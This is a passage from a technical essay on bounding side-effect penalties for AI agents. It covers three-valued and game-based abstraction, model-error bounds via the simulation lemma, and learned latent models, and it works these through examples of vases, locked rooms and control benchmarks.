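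When $T$ is the vault and the corridor is one cell, the corridor is unknown, because a may move leads from it into the vault but no must move does. The room and the whole statement are also unknown. After the corridor splits, $c_2$ is a "no" cell, and a must move leads to it from the room. The statement is therefore false, which is correct because an agent in that room can lock itself out of the vault. For a policy that always takes the key, "always" covers only the room, $c_1$ and the vault, and the statement is true.

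Godefroid argues in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* that three-valued models can both prove and disprove any temporal-logic property with the same amount of computation as traditional abstraction, which can prove only properties of all paths. Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan had earlier shown in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems* how to generate such models automatically from programs, for checking formulas that nest "on every path" and "on some path" in any order.

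An unknown answer can also guide refinement, as in Shoham and Grumberg's *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement*. Their later algorithm in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL* (2004) traces an unknown answer at the start back to the cell that causes it. The cause is always either a property that the cell leaves undecided or a may move that is not a must move. In the locked room, the search ends at the move from the corridor into the vault. Splitting the corridor into members that can make that move and members that cannot separates $c_1$ from $c_2$.

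### How a finer model can prove less

Splitting a cell removes may moves, but it can also remove must moves. Suppose a robot is upstairs in one of two rooms, which the model merges into one cell. Going down leads from one room to the west half of the lobby and from the other to the east half, and both halves have a door to the street. While the lobby is one cell, a must move leads from upstairs to the lobby and another from the lobby to the street, so the lowest possible reachability of the street is 1.

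Now suppose a modeler splits the lobby into west and east halves, perhaps because one of them contains a vase. Some upstairs states don't lead to the west half and some don't lead to the east half, so neither move is a must move. The lowest possible reachability of the street falls from 1 to 0. If the baseline is the robot standing in the street, the bound on the loss from going upstairs rises from 0 to 1. The designer can therefore prove less about the same building with the more detailed model.

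According to Onderka and Ratschan, Godefroid and his co-authors saw the problem early and suggested keeping the old cells alongside the new ones. Keeping the old lobby cell restores the route to the street. Shoham and Grumberg showed that this isn't enough. Suppose instead that the west half of the lobby opens onto the street, the east half opens onto a yard, and a bus stop can be reached from both the street and the yard. Must moves lead from upstairs to the old lobby cell, and from each half through its own exit to the bus stop. But the old lobby cell has no must move to the street or the yard, because neither can be reached directly from every state in the lobby. The model therefore can't combine the move into the lobby with the moves out of its halves to show that the bus stop is reachable from upstairs.

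Their repair is the must hyper-transition, which leads from one cell to a set of cells. It exists if every member of the first cell can move into at least one cell of the set. Upstairs then has a hyper-transition to the set containing the west half and the east half. A cell counts as "yes" if it has a hyper-transition to a set made up entirely of "yes" cells, so the robot upstairs can provably reach the bus stop. With this rule, a split never turns a definite answer into an unknown one. The number of possible hyper-transitions can grow exponentially with the number of cells, but Shoham and Grumberg build their models in a way that often avoids this.

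Shoham and Grumberg (2006), in *3-Valued Abstraction*, showed that models with hyper-transitions only on the must side were less precise than their cells allowed, and proposed a new class of models. Dams and Namjoshi (2004) proved that ordinary finite abstractions can't capture every branching-time property and used a richer structure, the focused transition system. Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) got the precision of hyper-transitions from a more compact kind of model.

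Onderka and Ratschan suspect that this complexity is the main reason so few tools exist. They knew of one, and it didn't support the bitwise operations common in machine code. They split inputs instead of states. Their method simulates forward from the initial state, treating each input bit as unknown. When the answer comes out unknown, it splits one input into 0 and 1 and simulates again. Every transition it generates is definite, so any uncertainty is about what is true at each state. Refining never loses a proof. On the landing-gear example, splitting one input was enough, while refinement with hyper-transitions took several rounds, though the comparison depends on picking the right input. Their free tool, machine-check, works on machine code.

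In the locked room, the input to split is the agent's choice at the door. Splitting it produces a corridor with the key and a corridor without it, and the model never has to merge them.

### A second player inside the cell

Must and may moves don't carry probabilities, and real penalties need them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, replace the two kinds of move with a two-player game like the one in the packet example. One player picks the member of each cell and the other picks the action, and the upper and lower bounds on the highest chance of reaching a target are:

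$$\overline R(c;T) = \gamma \max_{x\in c}\max_a \sum_{c'} p(c'\mid x,a)\,\overline R(c';T),$$

$$\underline R(c;T) = \gamma \min_{x\in c}\max_a \sum_{c'} p(c'\mid x,a)\,\underline R(c';T).$$

Both bounds are 1 for cells inside $T$, and value iteration starts from 0 elsewhere. Kwiatkowska and colleagues work without discounting, but $\gamma$ can be included by ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The bounds hold by the same induction as for bisimulation, with two inequalities in place of the equality. If the bounds enclose the true reachability of every state after $k$ rounds, then taking the best action preserves the ordering, and taking the minimum or maximum over members can only widen the gap.

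The lower formula also solves the problem with the lobby. The opponent picks one of the upstairs rooms, the robot goes down into whichever half that room leads to, and both halves lead to the street, so the lower bound is 1 before and after the split. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) proves in general that a finer partition never loosens any of the bounds.

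Keeping the two players separate gives tighter bounds. In a small example from the 2006 paper, the true highest probability of reaching the target is 18/19, about 0.947. The game bounds it between 8/9 and 1. An abstraction that doesn't distinguish the agent's choices from the uncertainty inside the cells bounds it only between 0.7 and 1. If the baseline reaches that target with certainty, the true loss is about 0.05, and the two-sided bound is 0.11 with the game and 0.30 without it.

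Kattenbelt and colleagues note that an earlier method by D'Argenio and co-workers, which used ordinary decision processes as abstract models, gave only an upper bound on the highest reachability. A designer could use that bound for the baseline, but using it for the current state would hide losses.

The game also copes well with near-misses, where bisimulation gains nothing. Take the row of ten vases, merged by the number of broken ones, with $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose that an attempt to glue a vase succeeds with a probability between 0.79 and 0.81, slightly different for each vase. With one vase broken, a robot that keeps trying gets back to ten intact vases with a reachability of $0.9p/(0.1+0.9p)$, which is 0.877 at $p=0.79$ and 0.879 at $p=0.81$. The opponent can do no worse or better than these extremes, so the bound on the loss of that target is 0.123 and the true loss is at least 0.120.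 (The same formulas apply if the range of probabilities comes from limited data and not from merging.)

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried the method on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a local network choose its own address. The device picks an address at random, sends four probes asking whether it is in use, and starts using it if nobody objects. With eight existing hosts and 64 addresses, the full model has 838,905 states. The researchers merged the addresses by hand into "fresh" and "in use" and simplified the message channels, which left 881 cells. The abstract model doesn't grow with the number of addresses. The lowest probability that the device ends up with an unused address is 0.999987, and the game bounded it between 0.999938 and 0.9999998.

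### Splitting where the bounds disagree

Someone had to choose the abstract states "fresh" and "in use" by hand. Kattenbelt and colleagues automate that step by starting with a very coarse partition, usually the initial state, the target and everything else, and refining it until the bounds are close together.

The method compares the opponent's choices in the lower and upper bounds to find cells to split. In the corridor, the lower bound for the vault comes from picking $c_2$ and the upper bound from picking $c_1$, so the choices differ in the cell that contains $c_1$ and $c_2$. One version of the method splits such a cell into the members that behave like the lower-bound choice, those that behave like the upper-bound choice, and the rest. The other version uses every member that attains the lower or upper value, and splits the cell into members that attain only the lower, only the upper,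 both, or neither. Whenever the bounds differ anywhere, at least one cell splits, so the loop always ends on a finite model. The loop also never separates two bisimilar states that begin in the same cell.

The table shows the largest model tested for each protocol. The loop stopped when the bounds for the initial state were within 0.01% of each other. The last column shows the time PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, took on the full model.

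| Protocol | States in the full model | Cells at the end | Time for refinement (seconds) | PRISM on the full model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 8 hosts and 128 addresses | 2,092,513 | 855 | 3,300 | 270 |
| Wireless network (IEEE 802.11) | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 4,625 | 90 |
| Ethernet collisions (IEEE 802.3) | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 3,580 | 134 |
| FireWire leader election | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 | 25 |
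| Randomized consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 34,133 | 14,956 |

Abstraction shrinks the models by a factor of about ten for FireWire and about 2,400 for Zeroconf, but checking the full model was faster every time. Building the abstraction took most of the extra time, because the prototype constructed the full model first. For Zeroconf, building it took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds. Kattenbelt and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat PRISM on models it can already handle. Later work built the games directly from program code, and PRISM now uses the method of Kattenbelt and colleagues to verify a class of probabilistic systems with real-time clocks.

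These results are good evidence that tight bounds are possible with few cells, but the experiments didn't measure everything a penalty needs. All five properties were lowest probabilities or longest expected times. The theorem also covers the highest reachability, but the results don't include how many cells that takes. Each test also had only one target. A penalty with a hundred targets needs bounds for all of them, and a partition that is good for one may be useless for another. However, refining the partition for one target can't loosen the bounds for the others, as long as every target remains a union of cells.

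The stopping rule still applies. If the upper and lower numbers for each target are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, at both the baseline and the current state, then the two-sided bound exceeds the true loss by at most $2\varepsilon$. A designer who only needs to know which of two actions does more damage can stop sooner, once one action's interval lies entirely above the other's.

### Guarantees from planning

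The same split between optimistic and pessimistic models appears in planning research. In *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish two uses of an abstract search space. In refinement, the planner extends a solution of the abstract problem to a concrete one, while in the heuristic use it solves the abstract problem only to estimate the distance to the goal in the original problem.

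Using an abstraction to estimate distances can give an upper bound on reachability, and using it to find plans can give a lower bound. In a world without chance, a target $n$ steps away has reachability $\gamma^n$. An estimate that never exceeds the true distance, which planners call admissible, therefore gives an upper bound. In the merged corridor the vault is one step away, so its reachability is at most 0.9 when $\gamma=0.9$, with or without the key. An abstract plan that the planner can always extend to a real one gives a lower bound, since the real plan has a definite length. An abstraction that is good for one purpose needn't be good for the other. The literature had usually treated the two uses as unrelated, and Bäckström and Jonsson set out how properties such as admissibility relate to those that refinement depends on. They also connect their results to spurious states, which a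 search can reach in the abstraction although nothing in the real world corresponds to them. A reachability score would count such a state as an option.

Hierarchical planners offer a tighter lower bound for some states. A high-level action such as "leave the room" stands for several detailed ways of doing it. Angelic semantics defines the action by the set of all states the agent could reach by choosing among them. The planner keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of this set. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the plan works and the planner can commit to it. If the optimistic set contains none, the planner can drop the plan. Otherwise, it has to consider the detailed ways of carrying out the action.

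"Leave the room" leads to the set $\{c_1, c_2\}$, and the agent chooses which of the two states it reaches. Since the agent can reach every state in the corridor cell, it can reach anything reachable from any of them, including the vault. The lowest possible reachability of the vault from the room is therefore 1, even though the corridor is a single cell and the pessimistic model gave 0. This corrects the penalty of 1/3 that the two-sided bound assigned to an agent for staying where it was.

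The same reasoning fails once the agent is in the corridor. By then it can no longer choose whether to have the key, so a lower bound for the cell has to hold even for the state in which it doesn't. Some planners ignore whether a detail can still be chosen. They settle the low-level details arbitrarily and rely on being able to undo a bad choice. This is reasonable for stacking boxes, but it assumes away the losses that a side-effect penalty is meant to measure.

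## How do errors in a learned model change the computed loss?

The bounds above assume a detailed model with correct probabilities. An agent in a new environment has to estimate those probabilities from what it has seen, and a very small error in one of them can make a permanent loss look temporary.

Suppose a broken vase stays broken for good. The broken state is then a trap, meaning a state with no exit, and the true reachability of an intact vase from it is 0. Now suppose the learned model gives the vase a probability $e$ of becoming whole again at each step. In the model,

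$$R = \gamma\big(e + (1-e)R\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

This is the formula for the vault in the merged corridor, with $e$ in place of the weight on the state with the key. The estimation error creates a chance of success that the agent can retry forever, as the merging did there.

| Escape probability $e$ in the model | Reachability, $\gamma=1$ | Reachability, $\gamma=0.99$ | Reachability, $\gamma=0.9$ |
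|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Without discounting, reachability jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $e$ is above 0, so the loss for the intact vase falls from 1 to 0. A more accurate model doesn't help unless its $e$ is exactly 0.

With discounting, reachability grows smoothly with $e$. Discounting at $\gamma=0.99$ works like ending the run after 100 steps on average, so an exit that takes 100 steps on average happens before the run ends about half the time, and one that takes 1,000 steps rarely does.

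### Knowing which transitions are possible

In a finite model, the list of possible transitions is enough to determine whether an agent can reach a target at all, and whether it can do so with certainty. The exact probabilities matter only when the chance of reaching the target is between 0 and 1. A designer who knows that broken vases never mend can therefore set the probability of mending to 0, and a broken vase will stay broken in the model however inaccurate the other estimates are.

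Even when the list is known, small errors in the model's probabilities can change some undiscounted scores a lot. Suppose that at each step a robot on a ledge climbs to safety with probability 0.001, falls with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays where it is. Its chance of reaching safety is 1/2. If the model puts the probability of climbing at 0.002, an error of only 0.001, the computed chance becomes 2/3. The chance depends on the ratio between the two small probabilities, which is hard to estimate from a few examples of each outcome.

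Without the list, the learner has to decide how to treat transitions it has never seen. A common method is smoothing, which adds an imaginary observation of every possible next state before computing the frequencies, so that no probability is 0. Suppose the model has two states, intact and broken, and the robot has watched a broken vase stay broken for 98 steps. Smoothing gives the vase a 1/100 probability of mending at each step. At $\gamma=0.99$ the loss for the intact vase is then about 0.50 instead of 1. After 998 steps the probability is 1/1000 and the loss is 0.91. If $\gamma=1$, the loss is 0 in both cases.

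Smoothing distorts the computed loss more in a larger model. Suppose there are 1,000 states, half of them with an intact vase. After the robot has observed the same broken state 998 times, smoothing still puts half the probability on the 999 transitions it has never seen. About half of those lead to an intact vase, so in the model the vase mends with probability 0.25 per step. Even if the robot has observed every broken state this many times, the computed reachability of an intact vase at $\gamma=0.99$ is 0.96, and the penalty misses nearly the whole loss.

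Neural networks have a similar problem, because the softmax function that usually produces their probabilities never outputs exactly 0. The form of a network can also create transitions that no amount of data would remove. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, give an example with three bits per state. One bit marks the goal, another marks unsafe states, and the last tells two unsafe states apart. From the start, the system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each unsafe state with probability 1/4. A model that predicts the three bits independently can at best get the frequency of each bit right. It then gives a probability of 3/16 to staying at the start and 1/4 to being both at the goal and unsafe, though neither can happen. They avoid this by predicting the bits in order, each one depending on those before it.

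A designer could instead delete every transition whose learned probability is below some threshold, such as 0.01. That removes false exits, but it also removes real ones, such as a repair with glue that works one time in 200. Like a missing skill, a missing exit can make the penalty count a loss that didn't happen or miss one that did.

### Counting only the routes the agent has seen

Krakovna and colleagues made the opposite assumption in their gridworld experiments. Their estimate of reachability starts at 1 from each state to itself and at 0 between different states. Whenever the agent moves from a state $s$ to a state $s^+$, the procedure looks for states $x$ and $y$ with known routes from $x$ to $s$ and from $s^+$ to $y$. It joins these into a route from $x$ to $y$ and keeps the shortest route found for each pair.

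In a deterministic world, every recorded route is real, so the estimate never exceeds the true reachability. But it can be too low, which affects both terms of the subtraction.

In the vase-and-lamp room with $\gamma=1$, a robot starts with no observations. If it first switches the lamp off, its model contains no way of switching it on again, so the starting state counts as lost and the score is 1/4, although the true score is 0. If it first breaks the vase, the starting state also counts as lost and the score is also 1/4, but the true score is 1/2. The model doesn't yet include the state with the vase intact and the lamp off, so the score omits the loss of that state. After the robot has switched the lamp back and forth a few times, the scores become 0 and 1/2, which are correct.

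The penalty misses the loss of options that the agent has never explored. A robot that has never opened the vault estimates its reachability as 0 from both the room and the corridor, so leaving the key behind adds nothing to the penalty for that target. The computed score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss. The estimate for the current state would still be a valid lower bound on reachability, but the two-sided bound would also need an upper bound for the baseline from another source.

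Chance also makes the procedure err in the other direction. Suppose a glue works once in a hundred tries and otherwise ruins the pieces for good. After one success, the procedure records a guaranteed route back, with a reachability of 0.99 at $\gamma=0.99$, while the true value is about 0.01. Later failures don't lower the estimate, because the procedure only adds or shortens routes. Krakovna and colleagues say that their approximation assumes a deterministic environment. Their estimate of attainable utility likewise keeps the larger of the old and new values, so a lucky transition raises it permanently.

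These assumptions did little harm in the experiments. The gridworlds were tiny, and the agents explored for 9,000 episodes, at a gradually falling rate, before the last 1,000. A perfect simulator also supplied the baseline, the state that would have followed from doing nothing, so the agents had to estimate only its reachability. An agent in a large world would make many decisions while its model still lacked most routes.

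### How accurate does the model have to be?

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If this distance is at most $e$, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most $e$ between the two distributions.

Suppose every transition distribution in the learned model, $\hat p$, is within $e$ of the true one, $p$. Let $\hat R$ be the reachability in the learned model and $D$ the largest difference between $R(x;T)$ and $\hat R(x;T)$ over all states $x$. For any action $a$ in a state outside $T$,

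$$\Big|\sum_z p(z\mid x,a)R(z;T) - \sum_z \hat p(z\mid x,a)\hat R(z;T)\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\sum_z (p-\hat p)(z\mid x,a)\,R(z;T)\Big| + \sum_z \hat p(z\mid x,a)\,\big|R(z;T)-\hat R(z;T)\big|.$$

The first term on the right is at most $e$, because $R$ lies between 0 and 1, and the second is at most $D$. Taking the best action on each side can't widen the gap, and the recursion multiplies everything by $\gamma$. So $D \le \gamma(e+D)$, which gives

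$$D \;\le\; \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The loss is the difference between two reachabilities, so its error is at most twice the bound for one. To certify the loss for a target within 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$, a designer needs $2\times 99\,e \le 0.05$, so the model's error $e$ can be at most about 0.00025. The limit is about 0.003 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.000025 at $\gamma=0.999$, because a longer horizon requires a more accurate model.

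Reaching that accuracy by counting takes many trials. For one action with two possible outcomes in one state, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees an estimate of the probability within 0.00025 with 95% confidence only after about 30 million trials.

The derivation resembles the proof of the simulation lemma, a reinforcement learning result that bounds how far a policy's value in an approximate model can be from its value in the real environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace an additional share $e$ of the probability at every step, so the misplaced probability eventually adds up to more than 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.1$, the bound above is 9.9, although the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1.

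Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the true and the modeled distributions of where the agent is. Each step preserves at least a share $1-e$ of the overlap, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-e)^t$ remains. Their bound on a policy's value follows from adding up these overlaps. To apply it to reachability, treat the target as a state that the agent never leaves and that pays $1-\gamma$ per step, so that arriving is worth 1 in total. Their bound then becomes

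$$D \;\le\; \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

which is the trap formula. The false exit from the trap is therefore the worst thing that errors of size $e$ can do.

The sharper bound never exceeds 1, but it hardly relaxes the accuracy requirement. Certifying the loss within 0.05 still requires an $e$ of about 0.00026. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from how the model learns, because a tighter analysis could improve the bound only slightly.

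A deadline can replace discounting. If the target counts only if the agent arrives within $H$ steps, then by the overlap argument the error is at most $1-(1-e)^H$. With $H=100$ and $e=0.001$, the bound is 0.095, close to the 0.09 that discounting at 0.99 gives. Like discounting, a deadline removes the jump at $e=0$.

Model errors also matter when the agent uses the model to find its way back, because the best route in the model may not be the best real route. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimized in the model falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the simulation bound. A target that is reachable in principle may therefore be harder to reach for an agent that follows its own plan.

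For attainable utility, the same argument has to include errors in the auxiliary reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are off by at most $\varepsilon_R$, the simulation lemma gives

$$\big|V_r(x) - \hat V_r(x)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, attainable utility can be as high as 100. If $e$ is 0.00025 and the rewards have no error, each value is off by at most 2.5, and the difference in value between the baseline and the current state is off by at most 5. That is 0.05 of the maximum, the same proportion as before. A reward error of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the error in each value. Designers write the auxiliary rewards themselves, so such an error would usually come from merging states whose rewards differ.

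The worst-case $e$ can be far larger than the typical error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a simulation lemma that instead uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model, so errors elsewhere don't raise the average. But relative reachability uses a different policy for every target, so each target has its own average error.

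### Cells whose members nearly agree

An abstract model can be wrong even if it is built from exact fine probabilities, because it uses one number for several fine states. The derivation above covers this case too. Suppose that the target is a union of cells and that, for every state $x$ and action $a$, the probabilities of landing in each cell are within total variation $e$ of those that the abstract model gives for the cell $\phi(x)$. Replacing the fine reachabilities with the abstract ones adds an error of at most $D$, and grouping the next states by cell adds at most $e$, so again $D\le\gamma(e+D)$. With $e=0$, this is the exactness result for bisimulation. If data and merging both introduce errors, their sum replaces $e$.

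In the averaged corridor model with equal weights, $e=1/2$ for trying the vault door. At $\gamma=0.9$ the sharper bound is 0.82, which equals the false reachability of the vault for an agent without the key.

For the row of ten vases, where the glue works with a probability between 0.79 and 0.81, a model that uses 0.80 throughout has $e=0.01$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the sharper bound allows an error of 0.083, but the true error is only about 0.001. The bound is loose because it covers the case in which all the model's error goes into a false exit from a trap. The two-player game instead computes how the variation can affect this one target.

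*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* studies four families of approximate state merging. In each, the best policy for the merged problem loses only a bounded amount of value in the original problem, but the bound holds only for the one reward being maximized.

Errors in skills add up across the states where a skill might end. Lobel and Parr apply their method to macro-actions, which they call options, and measure the error separately for each possible end state. Their bound replaces $\gamma e$ with $(|S|-1)\varepsilon$ in both the numerator and the denominator of the trap formula, where $\varepsilon$ is the error per end state. With 100 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound allows an error of 0.50 in reachability.

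### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A model can keep its uncertainty instead of settling on one estimate. An interval model stores a lowest and a highest probability for each transition, usually the ends of a confidence interval computed from the data. Any choice of probabilities within the intervals that sums to 1 is a candidate for the true model. If $P(x,a)$ is the set of candidates for action $a$ in state $x$, then

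$$\overline R(x;T) = \gamma \max_a \max_{p\in P(x,a)} \sum_z p(z)\,\overline R(z;T), \qquad \underline R(x;T) = \gamma \max_a \min_{p\in P(x,a)} \sum_z p(z)\,\underline R(z;T).$$

These calculations have the same form as the game for merged cells, except that the opponent picks a probability distribution instead of a member of the cell. A model is called robust if planning with it assumes the worst candidate distribution. If every true probability lies in its interval, the results are upper and lower bounds on the loss.

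If a transition has never occurred in $n$ tries, its probability lies between 0 and about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, since a more likely transition would probably have occurred. If a robot has watched a broken vase for 3,000 steps without seeing it mend, the interval for mending is from 0 to 0.001, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the reachability of an intact vase lies between 0 and 0.09. If the vase is intact in the baseline, the bound uses 0 as the reachability from the current state and counts the loss in full. Unlike smoothing, the interval model does not count a recovery toward reachability until the agent has observed it.

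The same uncertainty in the baseline can produce a computed loss when nothing was lost. If the person has eaten the sandwich in both the baseline and the current state, the true loss is 0, but the interval model can't rule out that an eaten sandwich comes back. After 3,000 observations, the bound on the loss for "there is a sandwich" is 0.09 with discounting and 1 without it ($\gamma=1$). More data lowers the discounted bound, and 12,000 observations reduce the highest probability the model allows for the sandwich coming back to 0.00025. No finite amount of data lowers the undiscounted bound, because any positive probability of return at each step makes an eventual return certain. Only outside knowledge that the transition is impossible would lower it.

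A single sighting of the vase mending can also remove the loss when $\gamma=1$. If the vase has mended once in 1,000 steps, the lowest probability of mending is about 0.00005 per step. At that probability, the vase is certain to mend eventually if the robot can wait indefinitely, so the computed loss is zero. A mislabeled camera frame could produce such a sighting. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same sighting raises the lowest reachability only to 0.005.

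If the agent has never tried an action, the probability of each next state has an interval from 0 to 1. In the upper calculation the action could lead straight to any target, and in the lower calculation it could lead to a trap. A baseline with one untried action therefore has an upper reachability of at least $\gamma$ for every target. If all known routes to a target are gone from the current state, the bound on its loss is at least 0.99 at $\gamma=0.99$, whether or not the baseline could really reach it. Missing data is then counted as damage, which is safe but makes the penalty nearly useless until the agent has tried most actions.

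The intervals also have to be correct all at once. A model with 1,000 intervals, each at 95% confidence, would probably have about 50 wrong ones. Requiring 95% confidence that all of them are correct raises the upper limit on an unseen transition's probability from about $3/n$ to about $10/n$, so the robot needs a little over three times as much data to get the same limit.

### Guarantees for learned discrete models

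Counting transitions works only if the agent revisits the same states, which it doesn't when states are continuous, such as the angle of a pole. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a discrete model of such an environment and measure how reliable it is. They start with a policy trained by another method. A neural network then learns to map each real state to a short string of bits, called a latent state. It also learns the transition probabilities between latent states and a distilled policy, which imitates the original but takes only the bits as input. The resulting models have between 512 and about 65,000 latent states, few enough for standard verification tools.

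The latent state is a learned state abstraction, and each cell is the set of real states that share the same bits. Some bits hold labels that the designer supplies, such as "unsafe". States with different labels therefore never share a cell, so a target defined by labels is a union of cells.

The quality of the model comes down to two local losses, averages over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. (These losses measure the model's error and have nothing to do with lost options.) The reward loss is the average difference between real and modeled rewards. The transition loss, $L_P$, is the average total variation distance between where a real step leads, in terms of latent states, and where the model predicts it leads. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the discounted chance of reaching a labeled target under the distilled policy differs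 between the model and the real environment by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

on average over the same states and actions. This is the error bound from before, with an average error in place of the worst one.

$L_P$ can't be observed directly in an unknown environment, so the method estimates an upper bound on it. At each step, it looks up the probability the model gave to the latent state that actually came next, subtracts it from 1, and averages the results. With about 33,400 steps, the estimate is within 0.01 of the bound's true value with at least 99.5% probability. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of states, which makes the method practical. An accuracy of 0.00025 at the same confidence would take about 53 million steps.

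However, the estimate counts real randomness as error. A perfect model of a glue that works with probability 0.8 gets an estimated loss of $1-(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.32$. Discretizing also adds randomness. If a cart rolls slowly through a cell, the model can only give probabilities that it stays in the cell or leaves. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge both effects and expect the real transition loss to be lower than their estimate.

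They tested the method on five standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The distilled policies eventually matched the original policies' returns, but most of the final transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. Their 2023 method builds the local losses directly into the training objective, distills policies up to ten times faster and generally produces better models. It also checks how likely the agent is to fail before the end of an episode, for example by tipping the pole too far. The table shows the results at $\gamma=0.99$, with the bound they imply, $99\,L_P$, in the fourth column.

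| Environment | Latent states | Upper estimate of $L_P$ | Bound on the error in reachability | Discounted chance of failure in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

A reachability can't be off by more than 1, so none of these bounds is informative. Even at $\gamma=0.9$ the smallest would be 1.2. Certifying an option score to within 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$ would require a transition loss about 500 times smaller than the one for LunarLander. The computed chances of failure may still be accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for errors this large. The good performance of the distilled policies suggests that the models capture much of what matters for control.

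A small transition loss could also come from a model that distinguishes almost nothing. In the 2021 experiments, an ordinary training setup for CartPole collapsed to two latent states. A model with only one latent state predicts the next state perfectly, so $L_P=0$, and every reachability loss computed in it is also 0. The reserved label bits limit this collapse, but only for the labels that someone included.

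### One policy, many targets

Better training might shrink the transition loss, but the guarantee would still cover only the distilled policy. An option score measures what the best policy for each target could achieve, and that policy may visit states the distilled policy avoids.

Suppose the distilled policy spends one step in 10,000 in the state with the broken vase, and the model wrongly predicts that the vase mends at the next step. This error is as large as possible but adds only 0.0001 to $L_P$, well below the 0.00025 bound that would certify a score if it held in every state. Yet the model gives the intact vase a reachability of 0.99 from the broken-vase state, when the true value is 0. As with the corridor weights, which also depend on how often the agent visits each state, a careful policy makes this worse, because it visits the broken-vase state less often and the error then adds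 even less to $L_P$.

Delgrange and colleagues give a bound for any two states in the same cell, but it multiplies the average error by 1/p + 1/q, where p and q are the two states' shares of the visits. If each share is 1/10,000, that factor is 20,000.

The proofs by Delgrange and colleagues also assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means that under every policy the agent keeps returning to every part of it. No loss is permanent in such an environment. They argue that the assumption fits reinforcement learning well because training runs in episodes and each new episode resets the world. But a deployed robot has no reset that mends the vase. Without the assumption, their guarantees hold only within regions that the agent can never leave. Once the vase is broken, such a region contains states with the broken vase but none with the intact one, so the guarantees could cover the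 current state but not the baseline it is compared with.

A guarantee about one policy is still useful for the current state. If the distilled policy provably returns to a target with a certain probability, the best policy does at least as well, which gives the lower end of the two-sided bound. But the guarantee only limits the average error. If that average is at most 0.01, the error can still exceed 0.1 on up to a tenth of visits, which may include visits to the current state. The baseline needs an upper bound, which requires a statement about every policy.

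A designer could train and measure a separate policy for each target. A hundred targets would require a hundred rounds of data collection, and the policy whose target is a broken vase would have to break vases during its round. Collecting the data in a simulator avoids this damage, but then the guarantee relates the model to the simulator rather than to the real environment.

Later work has extended the method, but the guarantee of closeness still covers only the policy under which the latent model was trained. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) alternates between improving a policy on the latent states and improving the latent model, so it needs no finished policy to imitate. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) uses latent models in environments that the agent can only partly observe, such as one where it can't see whether it is carrying the key.

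A global loss, the worst transition error over all states and actions, would suit an option score. Earlier work used global losses, but Delgrange and colleagues set them aside because they are often infeasible to measure. To measure one for the vase, an agent would need data on every way the vase could break and on everything it could try afterward.

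## Do learned representations keep the distinctions the penalty needs?

More data about broken vases helps only if the learned state records whether a vase is broken. The designer of a hand-built model chooses what its state records. In a learned model, a neural network called an encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers, and the training objective determines which differences between observations the encoder keeps.

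Suppose the encoder $\phi$ is trained so that a second network $\hat V$ can predict task value from $\phi(s)$, and the task is only to cross the room. The true value $V$ is the same with the vase intact or broken, so the error $(\hat V(\phi(s)) - V(s))^2$ can reach 0 whether or not $\phi(s)$ records the vase. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to record it. Some information about the vase may still survive, because the encoder's random initial weights mix the whole image into its output. But training does nothing to preserve that information, and a shorter code leaves less room for it.

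### Models that only have to predict values

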